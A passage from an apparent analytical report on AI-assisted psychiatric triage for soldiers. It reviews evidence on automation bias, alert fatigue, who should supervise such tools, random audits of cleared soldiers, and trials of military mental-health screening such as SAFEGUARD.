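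A medic can check an AI's sum of a PCL-5 score in a minute, but to check its rating of "moderate" he has to interview the soldier himself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. Supervision is therefore likely to be weakest for the judgements about urgency that matter most.

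Judging for oneself takes attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and military settings and explained automation bias by how people divide limited attention. A medic watching three wounded men will give less thought to a task that a machine seems to be handling. According to *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, people defer most when a system looks technically advanced, has an institution's endorsement, or is used under time pressure. An army-issued triage tool in a forward unit would meet all three conditions. The same article notes that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited, so the experiments below come mostly from other branches of medicine.

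### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

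Physicians given flawed chatbot recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unchanged ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained an error, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was probably about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so being free to ignore it gave limited protection.

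The trial showed that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but it had no group without AI, so it could not show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect support lowered their accuracy below its starting level.

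Supervisors may accept an AI recommendation even when they doubt it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject AI recommendations on 21 invented cases, 11 of which came with deliberately wrong advice. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, yet they accepted 374 of 748 (50%). They also rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%). After each case they learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly, which gave them reason to be suspicious. The result is a warning for military supervisors, although the participants came from a paid online panel that did not check their licences, and no army would knowingly deploy a tool that is wrong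 half the time.

Developers hope that explanations will help supervisors spot errors, but the evidence is discouraging. In Train the Trainers, each recommendation comes with written reasons, which Yarlagadda and colleagues present as a safeguard. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

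Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that supporting evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In their study, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with its sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, however, the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported CORA's, but in only eight of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. The physicians were not randomly assigned to see good or bad sources, and harder questions may have both produced more convincing sources and made physicians less sure of their answers. Still, a peer trainer has less training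 than a physician to help him reject a fluent but wrong explanation that a comrade is only tired.

Automation bias can be much smaller when the tool is accurate and the expert can examine the original evidence. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. The software's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers counted only 12 in which a pathologist did harm by adopting an error. A remote psychologist who has only a four-line summary of a conversation cannot check the original evidence as a pathologist can by looking at the tissue again.

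Warnings about individual cases may help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numeric rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

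The test favoured the traffic light because the researchers had planted the errors, and the three other models had no particular reason to share them. In the psychiatric triage study, by contrast, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 often missed the same emergencies. A traffic light based on such models could turn green for soldiers whose emergencies the models all miss, which would make the supervisor more confident in the mistake.

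An army can test its supervisors with planted errors, but only in practice cases. If a medic catches all ten wrong ratings in a drill, his true detection rate is probably above 74%. If he approves six of them, the army finds out before a real soldier depends on him. Clinicians should write these cases. In Train the Trainers, the agent that writes practice scenarios also comments on the peer trainer's assessments, partly to reduce his need for human instructors. If the agent's models do not recognise danger without suicidal intent, they are unlikely to write a scenario about it, and the peer trainer's training will have the same gap as the tool he supervises.

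### Alert fatigue

Repeated false alarms lead supervisors to ignore alerts, a problem called alert fatigue. The hypothetical tool for predicting suicide attempts would flag about 200 soldiers in the brigade each month, nearly all of them false alarms. A supervisor who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time, and might go several weeks without seeing evidence that he was doing anything wrong. Alert fatigue has the opposite effect from automation bias, but the same medic can show both, dismissing a red flag because the last 50 were false and accepting a green one because checking it takes half an hour.

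Too many alerts also delay the patients who need help most. In *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization*, Gupta, Kumar and Dang (2026) simulated an Indian hospital's outpatient department with 368 invented patients per session. Under fixed triage rules, 36 patients were rated high-urgency and waited about one minute on average. When the researchers simulated software that considered medical histories and reassessed everyone every five minutes, the high-urgency group grew to about 178 and its average wait rose to 52 minutes. The share of the most critical patients who saw a doctor within ten minutes fell from 100% to 94.2%, still far above the 30.8% under first come, first served.

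Gupta and colleagues regard the extra escalations as correct. However, most of them came from probabilities of deterioration that the researchers had built into the simulation, so it cannot show whether real patients would need the higher rating. It does show a limit on capacity. The number of doctors did not rise with the number of urgent cases, and they saw about 40 patients an hour under every system. Unlike real doctors, the simulated doctors also never tired of alerts.

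A unit can spot alert fatigue by recording how long a supervisor spends on each alert and how often he dismisses one. If a supervising medic's average time falls from four minutes to ten seconds, he has stopped reviewing. The unit then has to reduce the number of alerts or find a second reviewer, because asking him to be more careful will not help much if he still has 200 to read.

### When the pair does worse than one of them alone

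A human working with a tool can do worse than the tool alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and found no significant improvement in their diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who used conventional resources. *AI Consilium* describes two later trials in which AI did help physicians. In one, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient management decisions than those without it but took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues in 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

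The dermatology study has the same pattern. Based on the counts that Chanda and colleagues report, CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions and the physicians who used it were right in 82.6%, so they would have scored higher by copying all of its answers.

A human working with AI can also do worse than the human alone, though the evidence for this is thinner. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians assessed real case records for autism with and without software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. Their accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had deliberately included cases that the software got wrong.

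These results are a better argument for limiting which of the tool's recommendations the human may overrule than for removing the human. Removing the human may be reasonable for written cases that supply all the facts. In a forward unit, however, someone still has to notice that a soldier has stopped eating, get him to talk, and take his rifle, and scores on written cases don't measure this.

Suppose a tool assesses 100 emergencies and rates ten of them too low. Its supervisor accepts and rejects advice at the rates that Choudhury and colleagues found. The supervisor catches five of the ten errors but also rejects 16.5% of the 90 correct ratings, or about 15. If nobody calls a clinician after an emergency rating is rejected, 20 emergencies are missed, twice as many as with the tool alone. If the supervisor is only allowed to raise the urgency, five are missed. Real supervisors would probably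 reject fewer ratings from a tool that is right 90% of the time, but they would probably also catch fewer of its errors.

### Who should supervise

| Possible supervisor | Competence | Access to the soldier | Time | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered soldier | A short course and experience as a patient | Constant | Whatever his other duties leave | None over duties, weapons or transport | Friend of the soldier, subordinate of the commander |
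| Medic | Good on injuries, limited on mental health | Daily | None while treating casualties | Can recommend rest or evacuation | Part of the medical chain, but lives with the unit |
| Remote clinician | Full | By radio or video, if there is a link | Shared between several posts | Can diagnose and close a case | Outside the unit |
| Commander | None | Daily, but soldiers guard what they say | Little | Decides duties and transport | Needs the soldier for the mission |

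No one in this table meets all the conditions. The Train the Trainers design gives the recovered soldier the final say over escalation. Yarlagadda and colleagues argue that soldiers often trust a peer with similar experience more readily, and that someone who has been through treatment can recognise early signs. Both claims are plausible. A soldier who says "I had the nightmares too, and the clinic helped" can probably persuade a frightened gunner to accept help the gunner would refuse from a stranger. The recovered soldier also knows how the gunner behaved last month, which no remote clinician does.

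The main objection to a supervisor without clinical training is that experience seems to protect against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers were 79.7% accurate when the suggestion was right and 19.8% accurate when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the size of the drop may not carry over to practice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern in a simulation with 20 radiology residents. More training was associated with less than a tenth of the odds of automation bias,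 though the study was too small to give a precise figure.

In the autism study, Leroy and colleagues report that when the software was wrong, trainees were right in 0% of decisions and fully trained clinicians in 66.7%. This result agrees with the earlier findings but rests on very few decisions. The published percentages fit only one set of counts, which is none of four decisions for the trainees and four of six for the trained clinicians. Together, the three studies make it likely that less-trained supervisors defer more to the software, but none tested anyone with as little clinical training as a peer trainer.

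The software also works only from what the peer trainer enters, so if he hasn't asked about suicide, its assessment will leave it out too. When he compares the assessment with his own observations, the two will match because the software has only reworded what he entered, so his approval only looks like a second opinion.

Battle fatigue makes supervision harder. Yarlagadda and colleagues acknowledge that peer facilitators work under high cognitive load with little access to expert guidance, and their design adds the peer trainer's role to a soldier's ordinary duties. After a firefight, the peer trainer is as short of sleep as the rest of the unit. He may also have a stress reaction himself, which would leave the unit without its supervisor when it most needs him.

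The work may also harm the peer trainer. Suppose he was treated for PTSD after an ambush and now sits at night with a man who went through a similar one. He might see his own illness in every comrade and escalate them all. He might also tell the man that it passes, because he needs to believe this about himself. If he relapses, he may hide it to keep a role he is proud of. A unit that uses peer trainers should therefore have at least two, limit each one's caseload, and arrange regular calls with a clinician about the trainer's own health. Trainers should be able to step down without giving a reason.

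Medics can check the software better in one respect, because they can examine the soldier for concussion, heat illness or drug withdrawal. But medics who feel unprepared for mental health work may welcome software that recommends only rest.

A commander should not supervise the tool, because that would mean reading what soldiers said in confidence and judging a recommendation to remove a soldier from a patrol the commander is about to lead.

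In the best arrangement, as with mandatory triggers, the peer trainer or the medic can escalate a case at any time, but only a clinician who has spoken to the soldier can close it. Someone outside the brigade audits both decisions. When the link is down, the case stays open. This takes more clinician time than the Train the Trainers design, and it leaves a medic at a post cut off for weeks with open cases she is not allowed to close. She can still treat what she finds and keep people safe, and the open cases give her a reason to keep looking for problems.

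### The soldiers whom nobody reviews

Reviewing only flagged soldiers cannot find the ones the tool missed. In the first brigade example, the tool clears 3,176 soldiers, of whom 48 have PTSD. A perfect supervisor would discard every false alarm, but those 48 would still be on duty. If he wrongly discarded one in ten of the 272 true cases, the number missed would rise to 75. For a supervisor who reviews only flags:

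combined sensitivity = tool's sensitivity × supervisor's sensitivity

Neither factor can exceed 1, so their product cannot exceed the tool's sensitivity. Meanwhile, the supervisor finds his work reassuring because he spends his days correcting a tool that flags too many people.

The remedy is to interview a random sample of the soldiers whom the tool cleared. If a share m of them are missed cases, the chance that n interviews find none is (1 − m)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the army needs:

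(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m)

If 2% of cleared soldiers are missed cases, the audit needs 149 interviews. At the brigade's rate of 1.5%, it would need 197. If concealment halved the tool's sensitivity, 5.6% of cleared soldiers would be missed cases, and 53 interviews would be enough. A small audit is therefore likely to detect a tool that is failing badly, but it provides only weak evidence that a tool works well.

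Finding one case shows that the tool misses people, but not how often. If 2% of cleared soldiers were missed cases, the 149 interviews would find three on average. A result of three has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 5.8%, which is between 13 and more than 180 missed cases among the 3,176 cleared soldiers. If the interviews find none, the rate is probably below 2%, which still allows for about 60 missed cases.

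The calculation also assumes that the interviewer recognises every case, but soldiers who lied to the software may also lie to him. If he detects 70% of the missed cases, the required number rises from 149 to 213. He should therefore come from outside the unit, offer the same confidentiality as any clinician, and conduct the interview without knowing the tool's score. Someone other than the commander should draw the names from the full roster. If a soldier on the list is on patrol or in the sick bay, the interviewer should wait for him rather than interview whoever is free, because the soldiers who are hardest to reach may be the ones in trouble.

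At 45 minutes each, 149 interviews take about 112 hours, or six weeks of the time that the two officers have for assessments. An outside team could do them, or the brigade could spread them over several months. Interviewing only soldiers who scored just below the threshold would find more cases per hour, but it would miss the soldier who answered no to everything and scored zero. An army could add a sample of near-threshold soldiers to the random sample but should not replace the random sample with it.

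Random interviews can check a tool's results for conditions that a soldier already has, but not its predictions of suicide, because an interview cannot establish whether someone will attempt it next month. An audit of these predictions has to start with actual attempts and deaths. After each one, an investigator should find out what the tool recommended, who saw the recommendation, and whether anyone disagreed.

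### Where a human must act

An army cannot have a clinician review every output, so it has to decide which decisions software may never make alone. The first is whether to leave a distressed soldier by himself. Someone physically present should talk to him, ask about suicide and decide whether he needs company. A peer trainer can do this, since the only loss from staying too long is an hour of sleep. The trainer should not leave just because the software gave the soldier a low risk score.

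A human must also act before a case closes. A clinician who has spoken to the soldier should record, in their own words, the reason for closing it, and note whether the medic disagreed or the software's result differed. A case should never close automatically because a timer ran out, a score improved or no further messages arrived.

Before any information goes to command, a health care provider has to decide whether an exception to confidentiality applies and remove whatever the commander does not need. A dashboard that updates automatically skips this step, so when a soldier's status changes from green to amber, the commander learns about a mental health matter that no provider decided to disclose.

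A person must also approve any change to the model or a threshold, because a change affects every soldier at once and reviews of individual cases will not reveal its effect. In the brigade, raising the PC-PTSD-5 cut-off from three to four would clear another 38 soldiers with PTSD. Retraining the model on peer trainers' feedback can do similar damage by preserving errors the trainers missed. A clinician and an engineer should run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, including every miss the audits found. If the new version would clear a soldier whom the old one flagged, the clinician should review that case before the switch.

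## Does screening improve soldiers' health?

A tool can flag the right soldiers, under a careful supervisor, and still leave them no healthier. Suppose it correctly flags three sergeants with PTSD. One already sees a therapist, one never goes to his appointment, and one attends and recovers but would have recovered just as fast on his own. All three count towards the tool's sensitivity, yet none of them has gained anything. A correct flag helps only if it leads to care that works and that the soldier would not otherwise have had:

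soldiers helped = true cases flagged × share not already getting care × share who take up the care × share who recover because of it

Only the first factor depends on the tool's accuracy. To work out the net benefit of screening, an army also has to subtract the harm that being flagged does to both healthy and ill soldiers.

### Recruit screening in the Second World War

The US military first screened recruits psychologically in the First World War. In 1941, the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan helped the Selective Service System, which ran the draft, design a more thorough system of interviews (Warner and colleagues, *Effectiveness of Mental Health Screening and Coordination of In-Theater Care*, 2011). According to *War & Military Mental Health* (Pols and Oak, 2007), both programmes assumed that a man's vulnerability to a breakdown depended on fairly stable traits, such as his constitution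 and genetic makeup. If so, a psychiatrist could identify vulnerable men before they enlisted and send them home.

By the time General George C. Marshall stopped the screening programme in 1944, it had rejected about two million men as psychologically vulnerable. Psychiatric breakdown in the field was still about as common as in the First World War, or more common. *Mental Health Screening and Coordination of Care for Soldiers*, a 2011 editorial, attributes this to imprecise methods, disagreement among examiners, and thresholds so low that men were rejected for minor problems. Individual vulnerability was also only part of the cause. Psychiatric casualties rose with physical casualties, so a man's chance of breaking down depended heavily on how intense his unit's fighting was, which no interviewer could know in advance.

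Comparing two wars is a crude test, because the fighting differed and the rate might have been even higher without screening. The rejected men provide better evidence. An army rarely learns how the people it turned away would have served, but the US military later took many of these men back, and most served satisfactorily. Those taken back were probably fitter than the rest, so their records show that a great many rejections were wrong, but not that all were.

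After the war, the military excluded only people with gross psychiatric disorders. Most screening since then has tested for existing illness, which is easier than predicting who will break down. Researchers have returned to prediction with risk models such as those from Army STARRS, using far more data than Sullivan's interviewers had.

### A British trial of screening after deployment

Britain had no compulsory screening after deployment, so researchers could run a trial that withheld screening from randomly chosen units. The United States, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands could not have done this without suspending their programmes. The Ministry of Defence postponed its decision on screening until it had the trial's results, according to *The mental health of the UK Armed Forces*.

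Rona, Burdett and colleagues (2017), in *Post-deployment screening for mental disorders and tailored advice about help-seeking*, randomly assigned 434 platoons, with 10,190 soldiers and marines in total, to two groups six to twelve weeks after they returned from Afghanistan. Both groups answered the same questions about PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol on a laptop. In 274 platoons, the software scored the answers and offered each person advice on whether to see a medical officer, see a welfare officer or seek no help. In the other 160, everyone received the same general advice on where to find support. A letter repeated the advice within two weeks, but nobody interviewed the participants about their answers.

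Between 10 and 24 months later, 62% of the original sample completed another questionnaire:

| At follow-up | Tailored advice | General advice | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD | 10.9% | 11.5% | 0.92 (0.75–1.14) |
| Probable depression or anxiety | 6.2% | 6.4% | 0.91 (0.71–1.16) |
| Alcohol misuse | 11.6% | 12.2% | 0.88 (0.73–1.06) |
| Used mental health services | 12.4% | 13.4% | 0.92 (0.78–1.08) |

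An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common after tailored advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. For PTSD, the confidence interval runs from roughly 26 fewer cases per 1,000 people to 14 more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

Rona and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. In the screening group, 35% of people declined to see the advice, including 17% of those with probable PTSD. Some disorders also resolved, and others began, between assessments. Of the people with a probable disorder at the first assessment, 38% no longer had one at follow-up, while most of those who had one at follow-up had not had one at the start. Referral also does not always lead to effective treatment. In a US study that Rona and colleagues cite, 75% of personnel referred to mental health providers made contact, but 40% then attended only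 one or two sessions. Other research suggests that between a third and half of treated personnel do not improve meaningfully.

These losses add up quickly in the hypothetical brigade, where the tool correctly flags 272 soldiers with PTSD. If a third would have sought care anyway, as in the British control group, 181 remain. At the American rates, 136 of them contact a provider and about 82 stay beyond the second session. Between 41 and 54 improve, but if 38% of the 82 would have recovered without help, screening accounts for only about 10 to 23 of the recoveries. Clinicians have to spend more than 600 hours assessing 824 flagged soldiers to achieve them. The result is only a rough guide because the rates come from different countries and measures. Even so, doubling the take-up of care would clearly do more for the brigade than raising the tool's sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.95.

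The many new cases at follow-up also limited what the trial could detect. In the screening group, 207 people with probable PTSD, depression or anxiety at the start answered again. If 38% of them had recovered, about 128 still had a disorder, out of the group's 492 cases at follow-up. Curing all 128 would have reduced the total by only about a quarter. Curing half of them would have reduced it by 13%, less than the 20% reduction that Rona and colleagues had planned the trial to detect.

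Help-seeking is a more direct measure of whether the advice worked. Among people with a probable disorder at the start, 33% of the screening group, whom the software had told to get help, had seen a mental health provider in the past year, compared with 36% of the control group. These groups were small, so the data do not rule out a moderate increase. The control group had also answered the same questions, so if the questions alone prompted some people to seek help, comparing the groups would not reveal that benefit.

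Defenders of the American programme can point out that it screens people repeatedly and has a professional discuss the answers with each of them. Rona and colleagues reply, citing the study of anonymous responses, that soldiers who expect an interview may report fewer symptoms. They also note that, in US studies, screening identified fewer of the people who later sought help than self-referral, primary care and commanders did. Only another trial could settle whether compulsory interviews help more soldiers than they discourage from reporting symptoms.

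The British trial comes close to testing how a tool like Molhim would work in practice, because soldiers answered questions on a laptop, software scored their answers, and the soldiers decided what to do next. A fluent avatar might persuade more soldiers to seek help than the laptop message did, but its developers have not yet shown that it does. Because of an ordinary fault, the trial's software used a threshold of six depression symptoms instead of five and directed 16 people to informal support when the rules called for a doctor.

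### Screening before deployment, with care arranged in Iraq

An American study of screening before deployment had much more encouraging results. In 2007, Warner and colleagues compared three infantry brigades from Fort Stewart, Georgia, with three from other bases that joined the same division in Iraq. At Fort Stewart, a primary care provider asked all 10,678 soldiers about psychiatric diagnoses, treatment and medication. Anyone who met the criteria saw a mental health provider immediately.

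This second evaluation covered 819 soldiers. Providers held back 74, of whom 26 stayed behind only a month or two, until their medication was stable. Another 96 were taking medication that the rules did not allow, but were doing their jobs well and deployed with waivers. The mental health team and the brigade surgeon made sure these soldiers were seen at least monthly, and all 96 completed the deployment. Soldiers in treatment who were fit to deploy left with a plan for continuing treatment in Iraq.

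Over the first six months, 2.9% of soldiers in the screened brigades sought care for a psychiatric disorder, compared with 13.2% in the other brigades. For combat stress, the figures were 15.7% and 22.0%. The screened brigades had 13 psychiatric air evacuations, compared with 28 in the others. They also had 11 suicide attempts and gestures, compared with 20, but this difference could be due to chance.

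| | British trial | US study |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 6–12 weeks after deployment | Before deployment |
| People identified | Anyone with high symptom scores | Soldiers with recent care or current medication |
| What followed | Advice on a screen and by letter | Same-day evaluation, a care plan and follow-up in Iraq |
| Comparison | Platoons assigned at random | Brigades from other bases |
| Outcomes | Symptoms and use of services | Clinical contacts, duty restrictions and evacuations |
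| Result | No significant difference | Large reductions |

The difference in follow-up care could explain much of the contrast. All 819 soldiers in the American study were taking psychiatric medication or were receiving, or had recently received, care from a mental health provider. The programme therefore found few, if any, previously unknown cases. It kept known patients in treatment when they moved to a war zone, where a lapsed prescription or missed appointment can cause a relapse. British soldiers who learned that they probably had PTSD had to arrange their own follow-up care.

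But the American result is also too large for the programme to explain easily. The unscreened brigades had 1,365 contacts for psychiatric disorders and the screened brigades had 307, a gap of 1,058, but only 819 soldiers had received any extra attention. Even if the programme kept all 819 from seeking care in Iraq, it would not account for the whole gap unless some soldiers were counted more than once or treating some of them also helped their comrades.

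The brigades may have differed from the start. Warner and colleagues matched them well on age, rank, earlier deployments and enemy attack rates, but soldiers from one base also share commanders, clinics and habits, which these measures do not capture. The result may also reflect how contacts were recorded. Each brigade's mental health team logged its own contacts, but primary care staff did most of the monitoring of soldiers with care plans. If some of those visits were missing from the mental health log, the screened brigades would look healthier than they were.

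The two studies also treat visits to a clinician in opposite ways. More help-seeking would have counted as a success in the British study, while fewer visits counted as a success in the American one. Fewer visits could mean that soldiers were well or that they did not report their symptoms. The editorial points out that less than 1% of soldiers in either group sought care for suicidal thoughts, while 15.8% of soldiers surveyed in Iraq that year reported having had them in the past four weeks. The drop in air evacuations is harder to explain by underreporting, though it is based on 41 cases. Psychiatric News adds that the researchers did not track what happened to the soldiers who stayed behind, so the policy would have looked successful even if the problems it prevented in the deployed brigade had occurred in Georgia instead.

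The studies suggest that an army should invest first in care for soldiers flagged by screening. The evidence for investing in finding more cases is weaker, because the American study screened for known patients and did not test screening without coordinated care.

### Treatment near the front

Keeping soldiers with stress reactions close to their unit is the oldest treatment policy in military psychiatry. The evidence for it comes mostly from counts of soldiers who returned to duty, which were high in every war from 1914 to the Gulf War. These counts are a poor measure of health because an army that wants its soldiers back can return them to duty while they are still ill.

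Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon allowed a better comparison. Some soldiers with combat stress reactions received treatment near the front and others in Israel, depending largely on terrain, transport and the fighting. *The role of proximity, immediacy, and expectancy in frontline treatment* (Solomon and Benbenishty, 1986) found that more soldiers returned to their units when treatment was close to the front, prompt and aimed at return. Those treated near the front also had less PTSD a year after the war. The finding on return is partly circular, because a soldier who is already near his unit and whose therapist intends to send him back is more likely to go back whatever his condition.

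Solomon and colleagues followed up the men twenty years later in *Frontline Treatment of Combat Stress Reaction* (2005). They report PTSD in 24 of 79 men treated at the front (30.4%), 64 of 156 treated in the rear (41.0%), and 27 of 194 who had fought in the same war without a stress reaction (13.9%). The difference of 10.6 percentage points between the two treated groups was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of the rear to 23 in favour of the front). Men treated at the front did have significantly fewer PTSD symptoms and less loneliness than those treated in the rear.

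The rate of PTSD also fell as the number of principles applied rose, from 47.9% with none of the three to 38.5% with one, 32.6% with two and 25% with all three. This trend was not significant either, but one would expect a steady decline like this if the treatment worked.

Logistics did not assign soldiers to the two groups at random, however. A unit that could keep a psychiatrist nearby may have been fighting an easier battle than one that had to send its casualties out. The two groups did not differ in education, rank or earlier psychiatric symptoms, but nobody measured the severity of their reactions well enough to rule this out. The follow-up also reached 88% of the original frontline group but only 67% of the rear group. Every man received some treatment, so the study cannot show what happens to those who get none.

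Returning to the unit made no difference to later health, but the timing of the return may have. Among the roughly 30 men who went back after frontline treatment, half of those who felt they had returned before recovering had PTSD twenty years later, compared with 15% of those who felt they had recovered first. Some of this may be hindsight, because the men gave their answers in 1983, when those with lasting symptoms had good reason to conclude that the army had sent them back too soon. Even so, the finding suggests that software should separate "stay with the unit" from "fit for duty", since a soldier can sleep and eat near his friends for two days without returning to the line.

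### The harm of over-triage

The Lebanon figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from needless evacuation. If the gap of 10.6 points is real and would recur in another war, evacuating 50 soldiers with stress reactions who could have recovered near the front would leave about five more of them with PTSD two decades later. The true figure could be zero or twice as high. The estimate is still large enough to matter for a tool that overstates urgency as often as chatbots did in the psychiatric triage study.

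A soldier can also lose his role. In *Combat stress reaction and changes in military medical profile*, Benbenishty compared 360 Israeli soldiers treated for a stress reaction in Lebanon with 310 who had fought without one. After the war, the army lowered the medical profile, the rating of a soldier's fitness for different duties, in both groups, but much more in those treated for stress. Many of the treated soldiers probably were less fit, so the study does not prove that the label caused the larger drop. But a lower profile would only harm a soldier whom a tool had flagged by mistake.

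*Deployment-related mental health support*, a comparison of allied forces that served in Afghanistan, reports that none of them formally screened soldiers just before deployment. The forces saw little evidence that questionnaires predicted who would fall ill, and feared that screening could damage soldiers' careers and mental health, so they preferred to have commanders, chaplains and colleagues watch for signs of trouble. This avoids a formal label but depends on those people noticing.

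The 96 waivers at Fort Stewart show that a strict rule can easily over-triage. The medication rule made all 96 soldiers unfit to deploy, and software applying it literally would have removed them all, which is more soldiers than the providers held back. With monthly care, all 96 stayed stable and did their jobs. They were a selected group who had already been performing well, so their success doesn't justify deploying everyone on psychiatric medication, but it does support having a clinician review the rule's results.

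Removing soldiers from a unit also adds to the workload of those who remain. Suppose an outpost of 18 soldiers keeps six on guard around the clock, so each stands watch for eight hours a day. If three of them go to the rear after a tool flags them, the remaining 15 must each stand watch for 9.6 hours. The extra 1.6 hours come out of sleep or rest, and losing sleep makes the remaining soldiers more likely to screen positive the following week.

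A suicide plan still warrants immediate action. The harms of over-triage matter most for soldiers in the middle of the scale, who are distressed but safe.

### SAFEGUARD: testing help for soldiers at high predicted risk

The US Army is now running trials that could show whether an offer of help based on a risk model prevents suicidal behaviour. SAFEGUARD, which the Uniformed Services University in Maryland leads, moved from research on prediction to controlled trials in January 2026. The Military Health System describes three components:

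| Component | Soldiers | What they receive | Site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level Up | New arrivals at their first duty station | A group session on managing stress, emotions and relationships | Fort Hood, Texas |
| Operation Life Force | Those with a high predicted risk of suicidal behaviour | Five online group interventions, with skills training and suicide safety planning | Fort Hood, Texas |
| Pathfinding | Those who had inpatient psychiatric care at a military hospital | Six months of intensive case management by telehealth, on top of usual care | Nationwide |

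All three studies were recruiting in August 2026, and none had published results. Pathfinding compares its programme with usual care alone. The Military Health System calls the Fort Hood study a controlled trial too, but does not say what its comparison groups receive.

The researchers use records instead of questions because some soldiers conceal suicidal thoughts. On the Army's periodic health assessment, 99.8% of soldiers denied having suicidal thoughts, and 95% of the suicide attempts in the following six months were by soldiers who had denied them. About 70% of those attempts were by soldiers whom the researchers' preferred model ranked in the highest-risk quarter. A quarter of the Army is a large group to help, so group sessions make more sense than individual therapy. Operation Life Force presents its training as "mental toughness" to reduce stigma, and Level Up takes place at a general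 orientation, so it doesn't single anyone out.

Suicide attempts are rare even in a high-risk group, which makes a trial difficult. The hypothetical brigade of 4,000 has about 10 attempts in six months. If seven of them occur among the 1,000 soldiers at highest risk, that group's six-month rate is 0.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a programme that halves this rate, a trial would need about 6,700 soldiers in each group. To detect a reduction of a fifth, it would need about 50,000 in each. A trial would need fewer people if it lasted longer or recruited people at much higher risk. Pathfinding enrols former psychiatric inpatients, who are probably at much higher risk.

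A positive result would show that the programme helped the kind of soldier who enrolled, but not that the risk model contributed to the benefit, because the same sessions might work equally well for soldiers chosen by a clinician, or for everyone. To test the model's contribution, researchers could offer the programme to soldiers at all levels of predicted risk and see whether it prevents more attempts among those with the highest predicted risk. They could also randomly assign units to select participants with or without the model.

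A null result would be harder to interpret, because the sessions might not work, soldiers might skip them, or the trial might be too small. The model could still be ranking soldiers correctly, just as REACH VET identifies a high-risk group although researchers have found no fall in suicide deaths. If the trial were large and attendance were good, a null result would be a reason for the Army to change what it offers soldiers before it improves the prediction. It would also be a reason to hesitate before extending the programme to the other services, a next step that one of the researchers has suggested.

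Nobody appears to have published a trial that measures soldiers' health after a conversational AI tool has screened them. Neither the Molhim pilot nor the National Guard avatar study followed anyone into treatment. A useful trial would have to give soldiers who answer a paper form the same access to clinicians as those who talk to the AI tool. If the AI tool's users got a call from a psychologist the next day and everyone else got a leaflet, the trial would mostly measure the effect of the call.

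## Rules, responsibility and testing before use

Whether an army must prove anything about a triage tool before issuing it depends on who makes the tool, who reads its output and where they use it. American rules mostly govern companies that sell medical products and agencies that use software, and the main European law on AI exempts purely military systems.

### When software counts as a medical device

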